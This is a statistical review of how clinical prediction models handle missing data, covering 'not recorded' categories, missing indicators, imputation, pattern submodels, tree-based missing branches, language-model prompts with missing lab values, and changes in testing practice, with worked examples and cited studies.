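In *Predictors of treatment outcomes in adults with drug–sensitive Tuberculosis in Maharashtra, India*, Parthasarathy, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied 323,124 adults from 2021 and 2022 using Ni-kshay, the national platform where India's tuberculosis programme registers patients. Of these adults, 6.7% had an unfavourable outcome, such as death, failed treatment or loss to follow-up. The researchers kept patients with no entry for diabetes, HIV, tobacco or alcohol in the analysis as "not recorded". They ran a separate logistic regression for each factor, which also included age, gender and weight. The comparison group for the odds ratios below is patients recorded as not having the condition or habit.

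| Factor | Share not recorded | Unfavourable outcome, if present | Unfavourable outcome, if not recorded | Death, if present | Death, if not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2.3% | 1.43 | 2.57 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| HIV | 0.7% | 2.84 | 3.48 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Tobacco use | 18.3% | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Alcohol | 20.1% | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.57 | 1.46 |

Of the patients with no entry for diabetes, 14.8% had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 10.9% of recorded diabetics and 6.3% of recorded non-diabetics. A mixture of diabetics and non-diabetics like those on record would have a rate between those last two figures, so something other than diabetes must explain much of the excess.

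Among patients with no entry for alcohol, 8.3% did badly, compared with 12.3% of recorded drinkers and 6.1% of recorded non-drinkers. The patients with no entry could therefore be a mixture of drinkers and non-drinkers, but 36% of them would have to be drinkers, compared with 4.5% of patients with an entry.

Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore read the "not recorded" coefficient as a sign of how the health system performed, not as evidence about the patients' condition. A clinic may not have offered the test, or staff may have done it without entering the result. Some providers have weak links to the programme's screening, and some patients decline. Of the records with no tobacco entry, 93% had no alcohol entry either, which suggests that staff often left a whole section of the form blank.

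Some HIV entries may also be missing because the patient died before staff could test them or enter the result. In the first two months of treatment, patients with no HIV entry died at 4.91 times the rate of HIV-negative patients. After that, the ratio was 1.12, which is compatible with no difference. For patients with recorded HIV, it was 3.1 in both periods. Half of all the deaths came within 38 days, leaving little time for testing or data entry. The team did not plan this analysis in advance and treats it as a source of hypotheses, but the possibility matters to anyone building a prediction model from such records. On the first day of treatment, patients whose results are still pending would also have no entry, and the model would assign them the risk of patients who died before their results were recorded.

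The team also compared two ways of handling missing data. Model A kept the "not recorded" categories and all 323,124 patients, while Model B used only the 253,575 with a known status for all four factors. The odds ratios for HIV (2.84) and alcohol (1.67) were the same in both models. The odds ratio for diabetes was 1.43 in Model A and 1.44 in Model B, and for tobacco it was 1.20 and 1.22. No estimate for a recorded category differed between the models by more than 1.8%, or 2.1% when the outcome was death.

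This is reassuring about the recorded categories, but a large change was never likely. In Model A, patients with no diabetes entry have their own coefficient, so they can affect the estimate for diabetes only indirectly, through age, gender and weight. The comparison can't show whether the "not recorded" coefficient is stable, because Model B doesn't have one. Model B also can't give a risk for the 69,549 patients it leaves out.

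### Two versions of the American birth certificate

When the reasons for missing values are known, giving each reason its own category can show how different the groups are. Chen and colleagues applied their additive curves to data on American births in 2013 and deaths before the first birthday. About 10% of the records came from areas that still used the 1989 birth certificate, which had no question about the father's education. Elsewhere the form included the question, but some fathers declined to answer. The data had separate codes for these two cases.

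The model's scores average zero over all births, so a score above zero means above-average risk. Risk was slightly above average for refusals, perhaps because fathers with less schooling were more likely to refuse, and slightly below average where the form didn't include the question. The mother's smoking showed the same pattern, with risk clearly above average where she had not given the information and slightly below average where nobody had asked. A single "unknown" category would have combined births at above-average risk with births at below-average risk.

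The version of the form had nothing to do with any one father's schooling, so the score for "not asked" should have been about zero if families in the areas with the old form were like families elsewhere. The score was low instead, and when Chen and colleagues divided it by its standard error, they found the difference was too large to put down to chance. The areas evidently differed in social or other ways, so the score for "not asked" measures where a baby was born. The group was also shrinking each year as more areas adopted the new certificate. The remaining areas might be less and less typical, and Chen and colleagues expected a model trained on 2013 data to predict less accurately for their babies in later years.

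The same test can be run on any category for missing values. In simulations, it wrongly rejected "missing completely at random" in at most 8% of datasets and correctly rejected it in about 90% of datasets where the gaps depended on other data. But it only detects gaps related to the outcome, so it would miss the blank pain scores in the earlier catheter-infection example.

An analyst can split the category only if the source recorded why a value is missing. Often it didn't, or the analyst merged the reasons later. In the antibiotic models of Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, the single "unknown" level for a patient's last antibiotic presumably covers both people who never had an antibiotic and people whose drug has no name on file.

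### Whether to keep the category

The best argument for an "unknown" category is that excluding patients with missing data can bias the sample. Lee and colleagues excluded 5,520 of 8,664 lung cancer patients, mostly for missing or uncertain information on tumour stage, gene mutations or dates. The excluded patients were older, and 68.7% of them died within five years, compared with 57.1% of those who remained. A model trained on the remaining patients therefore describes a healthier population than the one the registry covers. An "unknown" category could have kept the excluded patients in the data and let the model estimate risk for new patients with no recorded tumour stage. It also marks which values are missing, so anyone can count how many predictions were made without them.

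The category's main weakness is that it mixes people with different risks, which can make a prediction worse when someone fills in the blank. One of the invented patients who were too ill to answer has an actual risk of 25%, but the model predicts 15%. Her daughter then tells a nurse that her mother has never smoked, the nurse records it, and the prediction drops to 5%. The prediction gets worse even though the new information is true, because the blank was the model's only sign of how ill she was.

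Explanations of individual predictions have the same problem. Many hospitals' software lists the predictors that raised a patient's predicted risk, and "smoking status unknown" may be near the top. A doctor can't treat an unknown smoking status, and might reasonably but wrongly suppose that asking the patient whether she smokes would make her safer. The problem is more serious when the unknown item is race or ethnicity.

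Rare categories cause a more technical problem. Of the 707 patients in the stress-index study by Weavil and colleagues, only two had no body mass index. If neither had been admitted to hospital, ordinary logistic regression would have pushed the coefficient on "missing" towards minus infinity, giving any later patient without a body mass index a risk of practically zero. The team could not cross-validate the models that treated missingness as a category, because some splits left a category out of the training data. Triglycerides and cholesterol come from one blood test, so the same patients lacked both results. The two "missing" columns were therefore identical, and the software had to drop one. A reader who sees a coefficient for missing cholesterol and none for missing triglycerides could easily think that only missing cholesterol matters.

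Scikit-learn can pool categories that fall below a chosen frequency. This makes the estimates more stable, but it may group "unknown" with rare real answers, such as "smokes a pipe". When only a few values are missing, it is probably better to estimate them from the patient's other data. An "unknown" category makes most sense when missing values are common and mostly have one cause, which will persist once the model is in use. Even then, it suits prediction better than estimating a treatment's effect, where it can leave bias from an incompletely recorded confounder.

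### Missing fields in records written as text

A large language model can read a patient's record as text, without columns, but whoever prepares the text still has to decide whether to omit a missing test or state that it was not measured. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi compared these options in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025). They gave language models the laboratory results from the first 48 hours of 500 emergency admissions to an American coronary care unit, and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. One version of the text omitted missing tests, and another listed them as "Not measured". A third added an instruction about what gaps can mean, for example, that doctors may skip a test because a patient is stable.

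The team scored the answers by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and answering 50% for everyone gives 0.693.

| Size of Qwen-3 model (billions of parameters) | Tests left out | "Not measured" | "Not measured" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.836 |
| 8 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.507 |
| 14 | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.426 |
| 32 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.489 |

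Labelling missing values "Not measured" changed the predictions for individual patients, but it made them worse about as often as better, and average performance hardly changed. Explaining what the gaps meant helped models of every size. Asking the models to work out for themselves what the gaps might mean gave no consistent benefit and made the two largest models worse. When the prompt also contained 50 example patients with their outcomes, the label lowered the smallest model's log-loss from 0.836 to 0.602 but made much less difference to the other models.

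The explanation may have worked partly by lowering predicted risks overall. The smallest model did worse than predicting 50% for every patient, so it was often confidently wrong. If it had been predicting too many deaths, almost any hint that untested patients are stable could have improved its predictions. The explanation also assumes a reason for the missing tests, and it would mislead a model about patients who went to surgery before anyone could draw blood. All the models were small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may make better use of the label without an explanation.

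The word used to mark a missing value can also affect predictions. *Mind the Missing* (2025) describes a method that converts series of vital signs into input for a language model and puts a word at each gap. "Missing" gave better predictions than "Null", and both did better than unrelated words such as "Apple".

Another approach is to have the language model report what is unknown and leave the calculation to ordinary code. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this on six standard medical formulas, most of them risk scores, and 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. A language model read each note and marked every item as present, absent or unknown, and the code then calculated which totals were still possible. On the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points is low risk and 4 to 6 is moderate. Troponin is worth 0 to 2 points, so a patient with 2 points so far and no troponin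 result could total 2 to 4, which spans both groups, and the program prompts for the result. If she had 0 points so far, she would be low risk whatever the troponin result, and the program would not prompt for it.

This method put 99.4% of cases in the right category when a simulated clinician answered its questions. Treating unknown items as normal put 91.2% in the right category and 8.5% in too low a category, compared with 0.1% too low for the method that asked. The advantage came largely from asking, which a model that runs overnight on stored records can't do. Vera Zúñiga had also chosen the cases so that in half of them the missing items could change the category. On 584 published case reports, where nobody could answer questions, treating unknown items as normal gave the right category 69% of the time, and only 22% of the time for the HEART score.

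## Adding a missing indicator

A categorical predictor such as smoking can have an "unknown" level, but a column of cholesterol results can hold only numbers. To mark a gap there, analysts usually fill the cell with some constant c and record the gap in a second column, the missing indicator M. Let X* be the filled column, equal to X when there is a result and to c when there isn't. The model is then

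prediction = a + b₁X* + b₂M

where the prediction is the risk itself in a linear model and the log-odds in a logistic one. Other predictors add terms of their own.

In ordinary regression, the choice of c has no effect on anyone's prediction. The proof takes two lines:

- with a result (M = 0), prediction = a + b₁X
- without one (M = 1), prediction = a + b₁c + b₂

The constant c doesn't appear in the first line, and in the second, b₂ can take whatever value best fits the untested patients. Every c therefore allows the same possible predictions, so fitting produces the same ones. Switching from c to c′ changes only the indicator's coefficient, from b₂ to b₂ + b₁(c − c′). This is why that coefficient went from +15 to −15 points in the lactate example while every predicted risk stayed the same.

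b₂ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the fill value c. If c is the average cholesterol, b₂ compares an untested patient with a tested patient who has average cholesterol, but if c is 0, it compares them with a hypothetical patient who has a cholesterol of 0. A positive b₂ in a published model is not evidence that untested patients are at higher risk unless the paper also reports c.

### Models in which the fill still matters

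The proof assumes that b₂ can take any value without penalty. Many models penalize large coefficients to limit overfitting, and some fills then lead to a larger penalty than others. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ(b₁² + b₂²) to the average squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a fill of 99 in the lactate data, b₂ would have to be −975 percentage points, so flattening the slope for lactate gives a smaller total. With λ = 0.01, a patient with a lactate of 2 and an actual risk of 10% gets a prediction of 11.4% if the fill is 0 and 20.0% if it is 99. Putting the columns on a common scale first, as much software does, doesn't remove the problem. With a penalty and an indicator, it is safer to fill with an ordinary value such as the average. For trees without an indicator, an impossible value was safer because the fill itself had to show that the measurement was missing.

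An indicator alone can't correct for the fill value c when the model includes an interaction with cholesterol. Suppose the model includes the product of cholesterol and age, with coefficient b₃. For an untested patient this term is b₃ × c × age, so the fill changes how steeply her predicted risk rises with age. The indicator M only adds a fixed amount, so it can't correct the slope, but adding the product M × age can. A squared cholesterol term doesn't need this correction, since c² is the same for every untested patient and b₂ can absorb its effect.

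A neural network could in principle adapt to any fill value c. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so changing the weight on the missing indicator M can cancel a change in c. But training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, often with a weight penalty or early stopping, so two networks trained with different fills may learn different functions even though they could represent the same one.

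### Bias when the aim is to estimate an effect

Epidemiologists distrusted missing indicators long before machine-learning researchers adopted them, because the indicators can bias estimates of causal effects. Greenland and Finkle warned in 1995 that this can happen even when values are missing completely at random, and Groenwold, White and colleagues repeated the warning in 2012.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half have severe disease and half have mild disease. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With or without the drug, 30% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones die, so the drug has no effect. But 26% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated patients, because more of the treated patients have severe disease. Severity is a confounder, and comparing patients of equal severity gives the correct effect of zero.

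Now delete the severity of half the patients by tossing a coin. An analyst fits

risk = a + t × treated + s × severe + d × M

to all 2,000. Among patients with a recorded severity, the model compares like with like and finds no effect. Among the others it has only the crude comparison, which shows a difference of 12 percentage points. The formula has a single t for everyone, so least squares averages the two results and reports that the drug raises the risk of death by 7.3 points. Dropping the incomplete patients would give zero, at the price of half the data.

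Song and colleagues have replied that this bias is usually small in the conditions epidemiologists meet. In a milder example, where doctors treat 60% of severe and 40% of mild cases and severity is missing for 10% of patients, the false effect shrinks to 0.4 points. In a randomised trial it averages zero because treatment doesn't depend on severity. The warning therefore matters most for strong confounders with many missing values, which are common enough in health records.

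Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, point out that the bias comes from filling the gaps with a constant rather than from the indicator. Suppose the analyst instead fills each gap with the expected severity given treatment, which is 0.8 for treated patients and 0.2 for untreated ones. Severity then accounts for the entire difference between the two groups (0.6 × 20 = 12 points), and t is zero with the indicator still in the model.

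### Why prediction is different

A doctor who wants to know a patient's risk doesn't need t to be the effect of the drug. For a treated patient of unknown severity, 26% is the right prediction, because being treated means she probably has severe disease. For similar reasons, Sperrin and colleagues argued in 2020 that missing data should be handled differently in prediction and in causal explanation. A prediction model estimates the risk given what the record contains, including the fact that something is missing. We can check its predictions against what happened, but we can't check an effect estimate that way.

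But it would be wrong to conclude that the bias is harmless. The single t also distorts the predictions.

| Severity | Treated | Actual risk | With indicator | With indicator and M × treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | yes | 30% | 31.5% | 30% |
| Severe | no | 30% | 24.1% | 30% |
| Mild | yes | 10% | 15.9% | 10% |
| Mild | no | 10% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Not recorded | yes | 26% | 23.7% | 26% |
| Not recorded | no | 14% | 16.3% | 14% |

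The prediction for a patient with mild disease who takes the drug is more than 50% too high, even though her record is complete. Adding the product M × treated lets the model give treatment more weight when severity is unknown, which makes every prediction correct. A decision tree or neural network can learn this product without an analyst adding it, which is one reason the old objection applies less to these models.

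### Indicators in hospital data

Two studies used data with values that clinicians had actually left unrecorded. In the Leuven catheter study, Gao and colleagues analysed 30,862 catheter episodes, 970 of which led to a bloodstream infection. They used 21 predictors to estimate the risk of infection over the next seven days and repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of the admissions. Filling missing values with a fixed value and adding indicators gave an average AUROC of 0.782 on the day it performed best. Filling with the median or the most common category, without indicators, reached 0.776, and regression imputation, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, reached 0.768. Adding indicators improved every imputation method, but the best combination reached only 0.783, so more elaborate estimates of the missing values added only about 0.001 once the model had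 indicators.

In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied 105,198 admissions to general wards at Duke University Hospital. Their models predicted every 12 hours whether a patient would die or move to intensive care. Of the 12 laboratory tests they used, five were missing in about half of the 12-hour blocks and seven in about 90%. The gaps were informative, since 71% of patients who deteriorated had at least one measurement of oxygen in arterial blood, compared with 16% of the others.

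The team tried five codings: the average, a value in the middle of the normal range, a draw from patients with similar data, four categories ("low", "normal", "high" and "unknown"), and an embedding. For the embedding, the network learns two pairs of numbers for each test. It uses one pair when the test is absent and the other, multiplied by the result, when the test is present, which makes the embedding a more flexible indicator. Drawing from similar patients gave the lowest AUROC in all three types of model, presumably because it treats untested patients as if they were like tested ones.

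The best coding depended on the model. For logistic regression and a simple neural network, which processed one block at a time, it was best to carry the last result forward and enter a normal value if there was none. For a recurrent network, which processed the whole sequence of blocks, the categories and the embedding worked best, and carrying results forward made the categories perform significantly worse. This is probably because a recurrent network can use the timing of tests, and carrying an old value forward makes it unclear when the doctor last ordered one. These results are for one outcome at one hospital.

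### Indicators in simulated data

Indicators have mostly brought smaller gains in simulations, where the researcher decides why values go missing. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic of these simulations in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*. They generated datasets of 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, with two correlated predictors. One predictor was complete and the other was missing in 10% to 75% of patients. Values went missing completely at random, or depending on the complete predictor, the missing value itself or the outcome. They combined these settings into 864 configurations and ran each 200 times, training on half the patients and testing on the rest.

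The study tested every model in two situations: one where new patients had the same pattern of missing data as the training patients, and one where the hospital required complete data before calculating a risk. For most configurations, the indicator barely changed accuracy or calibration. The large effects, both good and bad, occurred when missingness depended on the outcome.

In practice, such missing values come from something unrecorded that also affects the outcome, such as frailty or a doctor's worry. When new patients also had missing values, models with an indicator had a better c-statistic than a model trained and tested on complete data, because which values were missing provided information that the values themselves did not.

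The same indicator made predictions worse when the new patients' data were complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training patients have the outcome, and the predictor is missing for 80 of them and for 420 of the other 900. Of the 500 patients with a value, 20 have the outcome, so the model's average predicted risk when M = 0 is 4%. If the hospital then measures everyone, M is 0 for everyone, and the model predicts about 4% on average in a population where 10% will have the outcome. Sisk and colleagues found this kind of underestimate with both imputation methods, and with regression imputation the predictions were also far too extreme. They advise against indicators in this situation. In Groenwold's simulation, the sicker patients were the ones measured, so the model overestimated risk instead.

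When the gaps depended on either predictor, however, the indicator corrected the average predicted risk for new patients with complete data. A hospital that plans to require every value therefore needs to know something about why its old records have gaps, and it may not be able to learn this from the data alone.

Indicators made no difference in the simulated falls study by Ehrig and colleagues, but the study's design left them little to add. The team created 250 datasets with five visits per patient and removed 20% or 50% of the values for four predictors: walking speed, balance on one leg, use of pain drugs, and use of depression drugs. The AUROC was close to 0.75 in nearly every version. The model gave each simulated patient her own baseline risk, which already captures much of what a repeated gap could reveal. The team also used the outcome to fill the gaps, which is impossible for a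 new patient and may have blurred the comparison. The imputation was also poor. It got 46% to 47% of the missing drug entries wrong when the gaps depended on recorded data. When half the values were missing and the gaps depended on the drug use itself, it got 61% to 63% wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement over missing indicators comes from how much information the missingness carries. Clinicians in Leuven and at Duke decided whom to test after seeing the patient, so an indicator adds information that no other column contains. When a simulation deletes values according to age or body mass index, an indicator adds nothing to a model that already includes both. Indicators should therefore improve models in hospital data but help little in most simulations, which is roughly what the studies show.

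When missing values are filled with a constant, a flexible model can recognise that constant as a marker of missingness, so a separate indicator column adds less. Van Ness and colleagues (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, found that a large set of uninformative indicators can cause overfitting in data with very many predictors. They proposed adding indicators only for predictors whose missingness is informative, which performed at least as well as adding them all.

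Indicators can help even when the gaps contain no information, which is harder to explain. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) took 19 datasets from many fields and deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They combined four ways of filling the gaps with three types of model, with and without indicators, and the indicators generally improved the predictions. When they shuffled each row's indicators, so that the indicators still showed how many values were missing but not which, the neural networks did worse and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, stayed the same. The improvement therefore did not come from extra columns steadying the model or from a count of the gaps.

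They explain that the best prediction often has to jump at a filled value. Suppose a third of patients have a slow heart rate and a 20% risk of death, a third have a normal rate and a 5% risk, and a third have a fast rate and a 20% risk. A patient whose rate is missing at random has the average risk, 15%. The average heart rate is normal, so filling with it places her among the patients at 5%. If her other data are unrelated to her heart rate, no better estimate of it can fix this. The indicator fixes it by letting the model predict 15% when the rate is missing (M = 1). If risk changes linearly with heart rate, there is no jump, because patients with the average rate have the average risk. Accordingly, the theory of Van Ness and colleagues gives indicators a weight of zero in a linear model when values are missing completely at random.

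Le Morvan and Varoquaux also measured how much predictions improve when missing values are filled in more accurately. They scored both the filled values and the predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the R² of the filled values by 0.1 usually raised that of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, switching from filling with the average to a much better method raised the R² of the filled values by about 0.3 but that of the predictions by only about 0.0075. Adding indicators reduced the benefit further. In data on bicycle rentals, each 0.1 improvement in the filled values raised the R² of a simple neural network's predictions by 0.023 without indicators and not at all with them.

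The experiments used random gaps as the best case for imputation. When the gaps depended on the missing values, more accurate imputation helped even less. Simple models still benefited from imputation, but a team with a boosted-tree model and limited time would do better to find out why its values are missing than to refine its estimates of them.

### Imputation when nobody knows the outcome

Multiple imputation is still the standard recommendation for developing a model, according to the guide *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024). Software models the incomplete predictor from the other columns and draws a plausible value at random for each gap, repeating this to produce, say, 20 completed copies. The analyst fits the prediction model to each copy and averages the coefficients. The differences between copies show how uncertain the missing values are. Regression imputation uses a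 similar equation but fills each gap with a single best estimate.

Textbooks advise using the outcome to fill in missing values, because leaving it out can shrink real differences in risk. For example, say half of a group of patients have high cholesterol, and 20% of them have a heart attack, compared with 10% of the others. Half the cholesterol results are missing completely at random. If software fills these in by coin toss, the patients it labels "high" and "normal" both have a 15% risk. Combining the measured and filled-in results gives risks of 17.5% and 12.5%, which is half the true difference. If the software uses the outcome, it assigns high cholesterol to two thirds of the patients with missing results who had a heart attack and to 47% of those who didn't, and the risks return to 20% and 10%.

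A doctor with a new patient doesn't know whether she will have a heart attack, so the software again fills in her missing value at random, with even odds. If the hospital makes one draw, a model trained on data imputed using the outcome predicts 20% or 10% at random, although her risk given the record is 15%. Sisk and colleagues scored each completed copy separately, which is much like using single draws. When new patients had missing values, leaving the outcome out of imputation at every stage gave far better calibration than using it only in training. When new patients had complete data, multiple imputation with the outcome was best, because accurate predictions then depend on the true difference between 20% and 10%.

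In the example, averaging a patient's predictions over many draws gives 15% and removes the problem. Gao and colleagues averaged over ten draws and found no obvious difference between imputing with and without the outcome. Their explanation is that the predictors were only weakly related to infection, so the outcome was of little use for imputing the missing values. Both this and the averaging may explain the result.

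Regression imputation should never use the outcome. In the cholesterol example, it would fill in 0.67 for everyone who had a heart attack and 0.47 for everyone who didn't, so the filled-in value would reveal the outcome. A model trained on such data relies on information that isn't available for new patients.

Multiple imputation is also awkward to run in a clinic. Standard software often doesn't save the imputation model, so one workaround is to add the new patient to the training data and rerun the whole procedure. That takes time, computing power and access to other patients' records, whereas regression imputation needs only stored equations.

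Where staff take measurements often, an even simpler method may be enough. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used records of 886 children on breathing tubes in a San Francisco intensive care unit. They filled the real gaps to make a complete dataset, then deleted values 20 times for each combination of five mechanisms and three amounts, which gave 300 datasets for each of two outcomes. The outcomes were whether the child would be successfully off the tube 12 hours later and what the child's blood pressure would be four hours later.

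Carrying the last value forward reproduced the deleted values most closely and generally gave the best predictions, ahead of several forms of multiple imputation. The amount of missing data mattered more than the reason for it. The test was somewhat biased towards this method because the team had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring values, but the method also did best on values that had never been missing. It suits a unit where nurses record most things every few hours, but would be much less suitable for a general practice, where the last cholesterol result may be six years old.

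All these methods are designed to make filled values resemble real ones, so they remove most of the information in the fact that a value was missing. The model then gives an untested patient roughly the same risk as similar patients who were tested. An analyst who wants to use that information has to add a missing indicator.

### A separate model for each set of available predictors

Mercaldo and Blume propose pattern submodels, which use a separate model for each combination of present and absent predictors instead of filling in missing values. With cholesterol and blood pressure as predictors, there are four models: one uses both, one uses only cholesterol, one uses only blood pressure, and one uses neither and predicts the average risk. For a new patient, the hospital uses the model that matches the values she has.

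The model without cholesterol, for example, learns only from patients who had no cholesterol result. If doctors skip the test in healthy people, the model learns that group's low risk, so the method uses informative missingness even though M appears in none of the formulas. A related method, complete-case submodels, also has one model per combination, but it trains the model without cholesterol on all patients and ignores the cholesterol results that exist. This discards the information in the missingness, and the predictions can be wrong for patients whom doctors chose not to test.

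A plain indicator gives untested patients their own intercept but the same slopes as everyone else. Adding the products of M with the other predictors also gives them their own slopes, and a linear model then makes the same predictions as pattern submodels. In the severity example, the last column of the table shows the predictions two submodels would make.

Mercaldo and Blume tested pattern submodels on 9,103 seriously ill American patients with ten predictors. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of missing and observed predictors, 23 occurred. For combinations with 22 or fewer patients, too few to support a model, they used a complete-case submodel instead. On the original data, pattern submodels, multiple imputation and the other methods did about equally well. The submodels predicted better only after the researchers added 25 points to the severity score of every patient with no blood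 oxygen measurement, which made the missing values strongly informative. This shows that pattern submodels can use such information, but not that they usually improve predictions on hospital data.

Minimising the prediction error within every combination also minimises it overall. This guarantee does not extend to the AUROC, which compares patients across combinations.

### Branches that trees learn for missing values

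Boosted trees such as XGBoost can handle empty cells directly. For each split it considers, the program tries the patients with no value on each side and keeps the arrangement with the smaller error. Suppose 100 patients have a high troponin and 30 of them die, 300 have a normal troponin and 15 die, and 600 have no troponin value and 18 die. The sum of squared errors in a group of n patients with death rate p is n × p × (1 − p).

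| Where the untested patients go | Group with normal results | Group with high results | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the normal results | 33 of 900 die | 30 of 100 die | 52.8 |
| With the high results | 15 of 300 die | 48 of 700 die | 59.0 |

The tree sends untested patients to the normal side because their death rate was closer to that of patients with normal results. Doctors skip troponin when they are not worried, and the split has the same effect as if someone had built that knowledge into the tree. Another split may send the same patients the other way, and some versions of the method can give them a separate branch.

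Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that, with half the values deleted, XGBoost did better with these learned branches than with any imputation that lacked an indicator. Realistic imputed values were hard for XGBoost to distinguish from real ones. Adding an indicator restored that information, so XGBoost could also benefit from better imputation. In the children's data, boosted trees did nearly as well with learned branches or with missing values filled by the average as they did with the last value carried forward. Filling with the average worked less well in a penalised linear model, which can't treat one value in the middle of a column differently from those around it.

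The methods thus differ in what a hospital has to keep for new patients and in whether the gap itself can move the prediction.

| Method | What the hospital must keep | Whether the gap itself affects the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and indicator | The constant and the extra coefficients | Yes, openly |
| Constant alone | The constant | Yes, if the model can single it out |
| Multiple imputation | Often the training data | Not by design |
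| Regression imputation | Equations for the missing predictors | Not by design |
| Last value carried forward | The patient's earlier results | Not by design |
| Complete-case submodels | One model per combination | No |
| Pattern submodels | One model per combination | Yes, without an indicator |
| Learned branches | The trees | Yes, without an indicator |

Digitale and colleagues left missing indicators out of their models because a change in hospital practice can make the indicators misleading. They acknowledge that trees may exploit the same missingness patterns when they learn which branch to send missing values down, and they recommend monitoring for changes in which values are missing. This monitoring is easy to forget when the predictors include no indicators.

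## When the reasons for missing data change

The argument for letting a model use missingness, despite the risk that hospital practice will change, has four premises:

1. In the training data, the absence of a value predicts the outcome.
2. Values will go missing for the same reasons where the hospital uses the model.
3. Using the model will not change who gets tested.
4. Better accuracy on average is what matters.

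If all four are true, a model that ignores missingness discards useful information that is already available. Developers can use training data to test only the first. The second and third are predictions about a hospital that has not yet started using the model, and the fourth is a judgement about the model's purpose.

### Whether absence predicts the outcome

Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two risks that a model can estimate for a patient whose record has gaps:

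- ignoring missingness, P(Y = 1 | recorded values)
- using missingness, P(Y = 1 | recorded values, which values are missing)

In one example, a model predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury often cannot say what they take, so a missing answer raises the estimated risk. Having any answer on record lowers it a little, because the patient was able to speak. An estimate that takes into account whether the answer is missing therefore differs from one that does not, and is more accurate on average because it uses more information.

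The first premise seems to hold in Catoire and colleagues' own data, which cover 678 patients admitted to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-energy accidents. Of the 121 patients with no entry for low blood oxygen, 40% had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the others. It is less clear why the entries were missing. The researchers suggest that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look stable, but then the patients without an entry should have had fewer severe injuries. Anyone forecasting the effect of making the measurement routine would need to know the real reason.

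The gain in accuracy was also small. The team used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Pattern submodels, which use missingness, scored 0.165. Multiple imputation scored 0.228 without missingness indicators and 0.299 with them. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would score 0.170, so the submodels were only slightly better than a constant prediction, and both versions of multiple imputation were worse. Catoire and colleagues attribute the indicators' poor result to the lack of interaction terms. That alone should not make a logistic regression worse than a constant prediction, so something else probably went wrong too.

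A cautious hospital might prefer the risk that ignores missingness, since it doesn't depend on who gets tested. But estimating it requires knowing how often the outcome occurs among, for example, untested patients with high cholesterol, and the records don't show which untested patients those are. Multiple imputation solves this problem only if values are missing at random, or under a slightly weaker condition, and the hospital can't test either assumption from its records. The risk that uses missingness can be estimated without such an assumption, because every record shows which values are missing, but applying it to future patients assumes that the reasons for missing data will stay the same.

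### Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold's simulation of 20,000 patients, about half of them with no recorded value for the predictor, shows what happens when the assumption about the future fails. Each patient had a predictor X and a hidden trait U, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trait stands for whatever a doctor notices that never enters the record. Two formulas set the chance of the outcome and the chance that X was missing:

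log-odds of the outcome = −5 + 3X + 5U

log-odds that X is missing = 3 − 2X − 2U − 4XU

A patient with X and U both near 0 had a 95% chance of a missing value, while a patient with both near 1 had less than a 1% chance.

He trained models on these data after handling the missing values in four ways: zeros plus an indicator, the average plus an indicator, dropping patients with incomplete data, and multiple imputation. He then applied each model to 20,000 new patients under four patterns of testing. The table gives the c-statistic, with calibration-in-the-large in brackets. Calibration-in-the-large is the amount that must be added to every patient's log-odds to make the average prediction match the outcome rate, so a negative number means the predicted risks are too high.

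| Testing of new patients | Zeros and indicator | Average and indicator | Complete patients only | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasons as in training | 0.699 (0.02) | 0.699 (0.02) | 0.618 (0.02) | 0.622 (0.02) |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 (−0.47) | 0.663 (−0.47) | 0.663 (−0.47) | 0.663 (0.20) |
| A random half measured | 0.541 (0.12) | 0.541 (0.21) | 0.662 (−0.46) | 0.663 (0.21) |
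| Nobody measured | 0.500 (0.78) | not possible | not possible | not possible |

As long as the reasons for testing stayed the same, coding missing values as zeros with a missingness indicator scored higher (0.699) than using complete data (0.663), because whether a value was missing gave information about U.

That advantage disappeared when everyone was measured. The calibration-in-the-large of −0.467 means the predicted odds were about 1.6 times too high. The model trained only on patients with complete data did equally badly, so dropping patients with missing data does not protect against a change in testing.

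The average prediction is most misleading when a random half of patients have a value. With zeros and an indicator, it was only 2.4 percentage points too low, because two larger errors nearly cancelled. Groenwold's results for the other patterns show both errors, with predictions about 10 points too high when everybody had a value and 15 points too low when nobody did. The c-statistic fell to 0.541 because the model still ranked untested patients as low-risk, although chance alone had decided who was tested.

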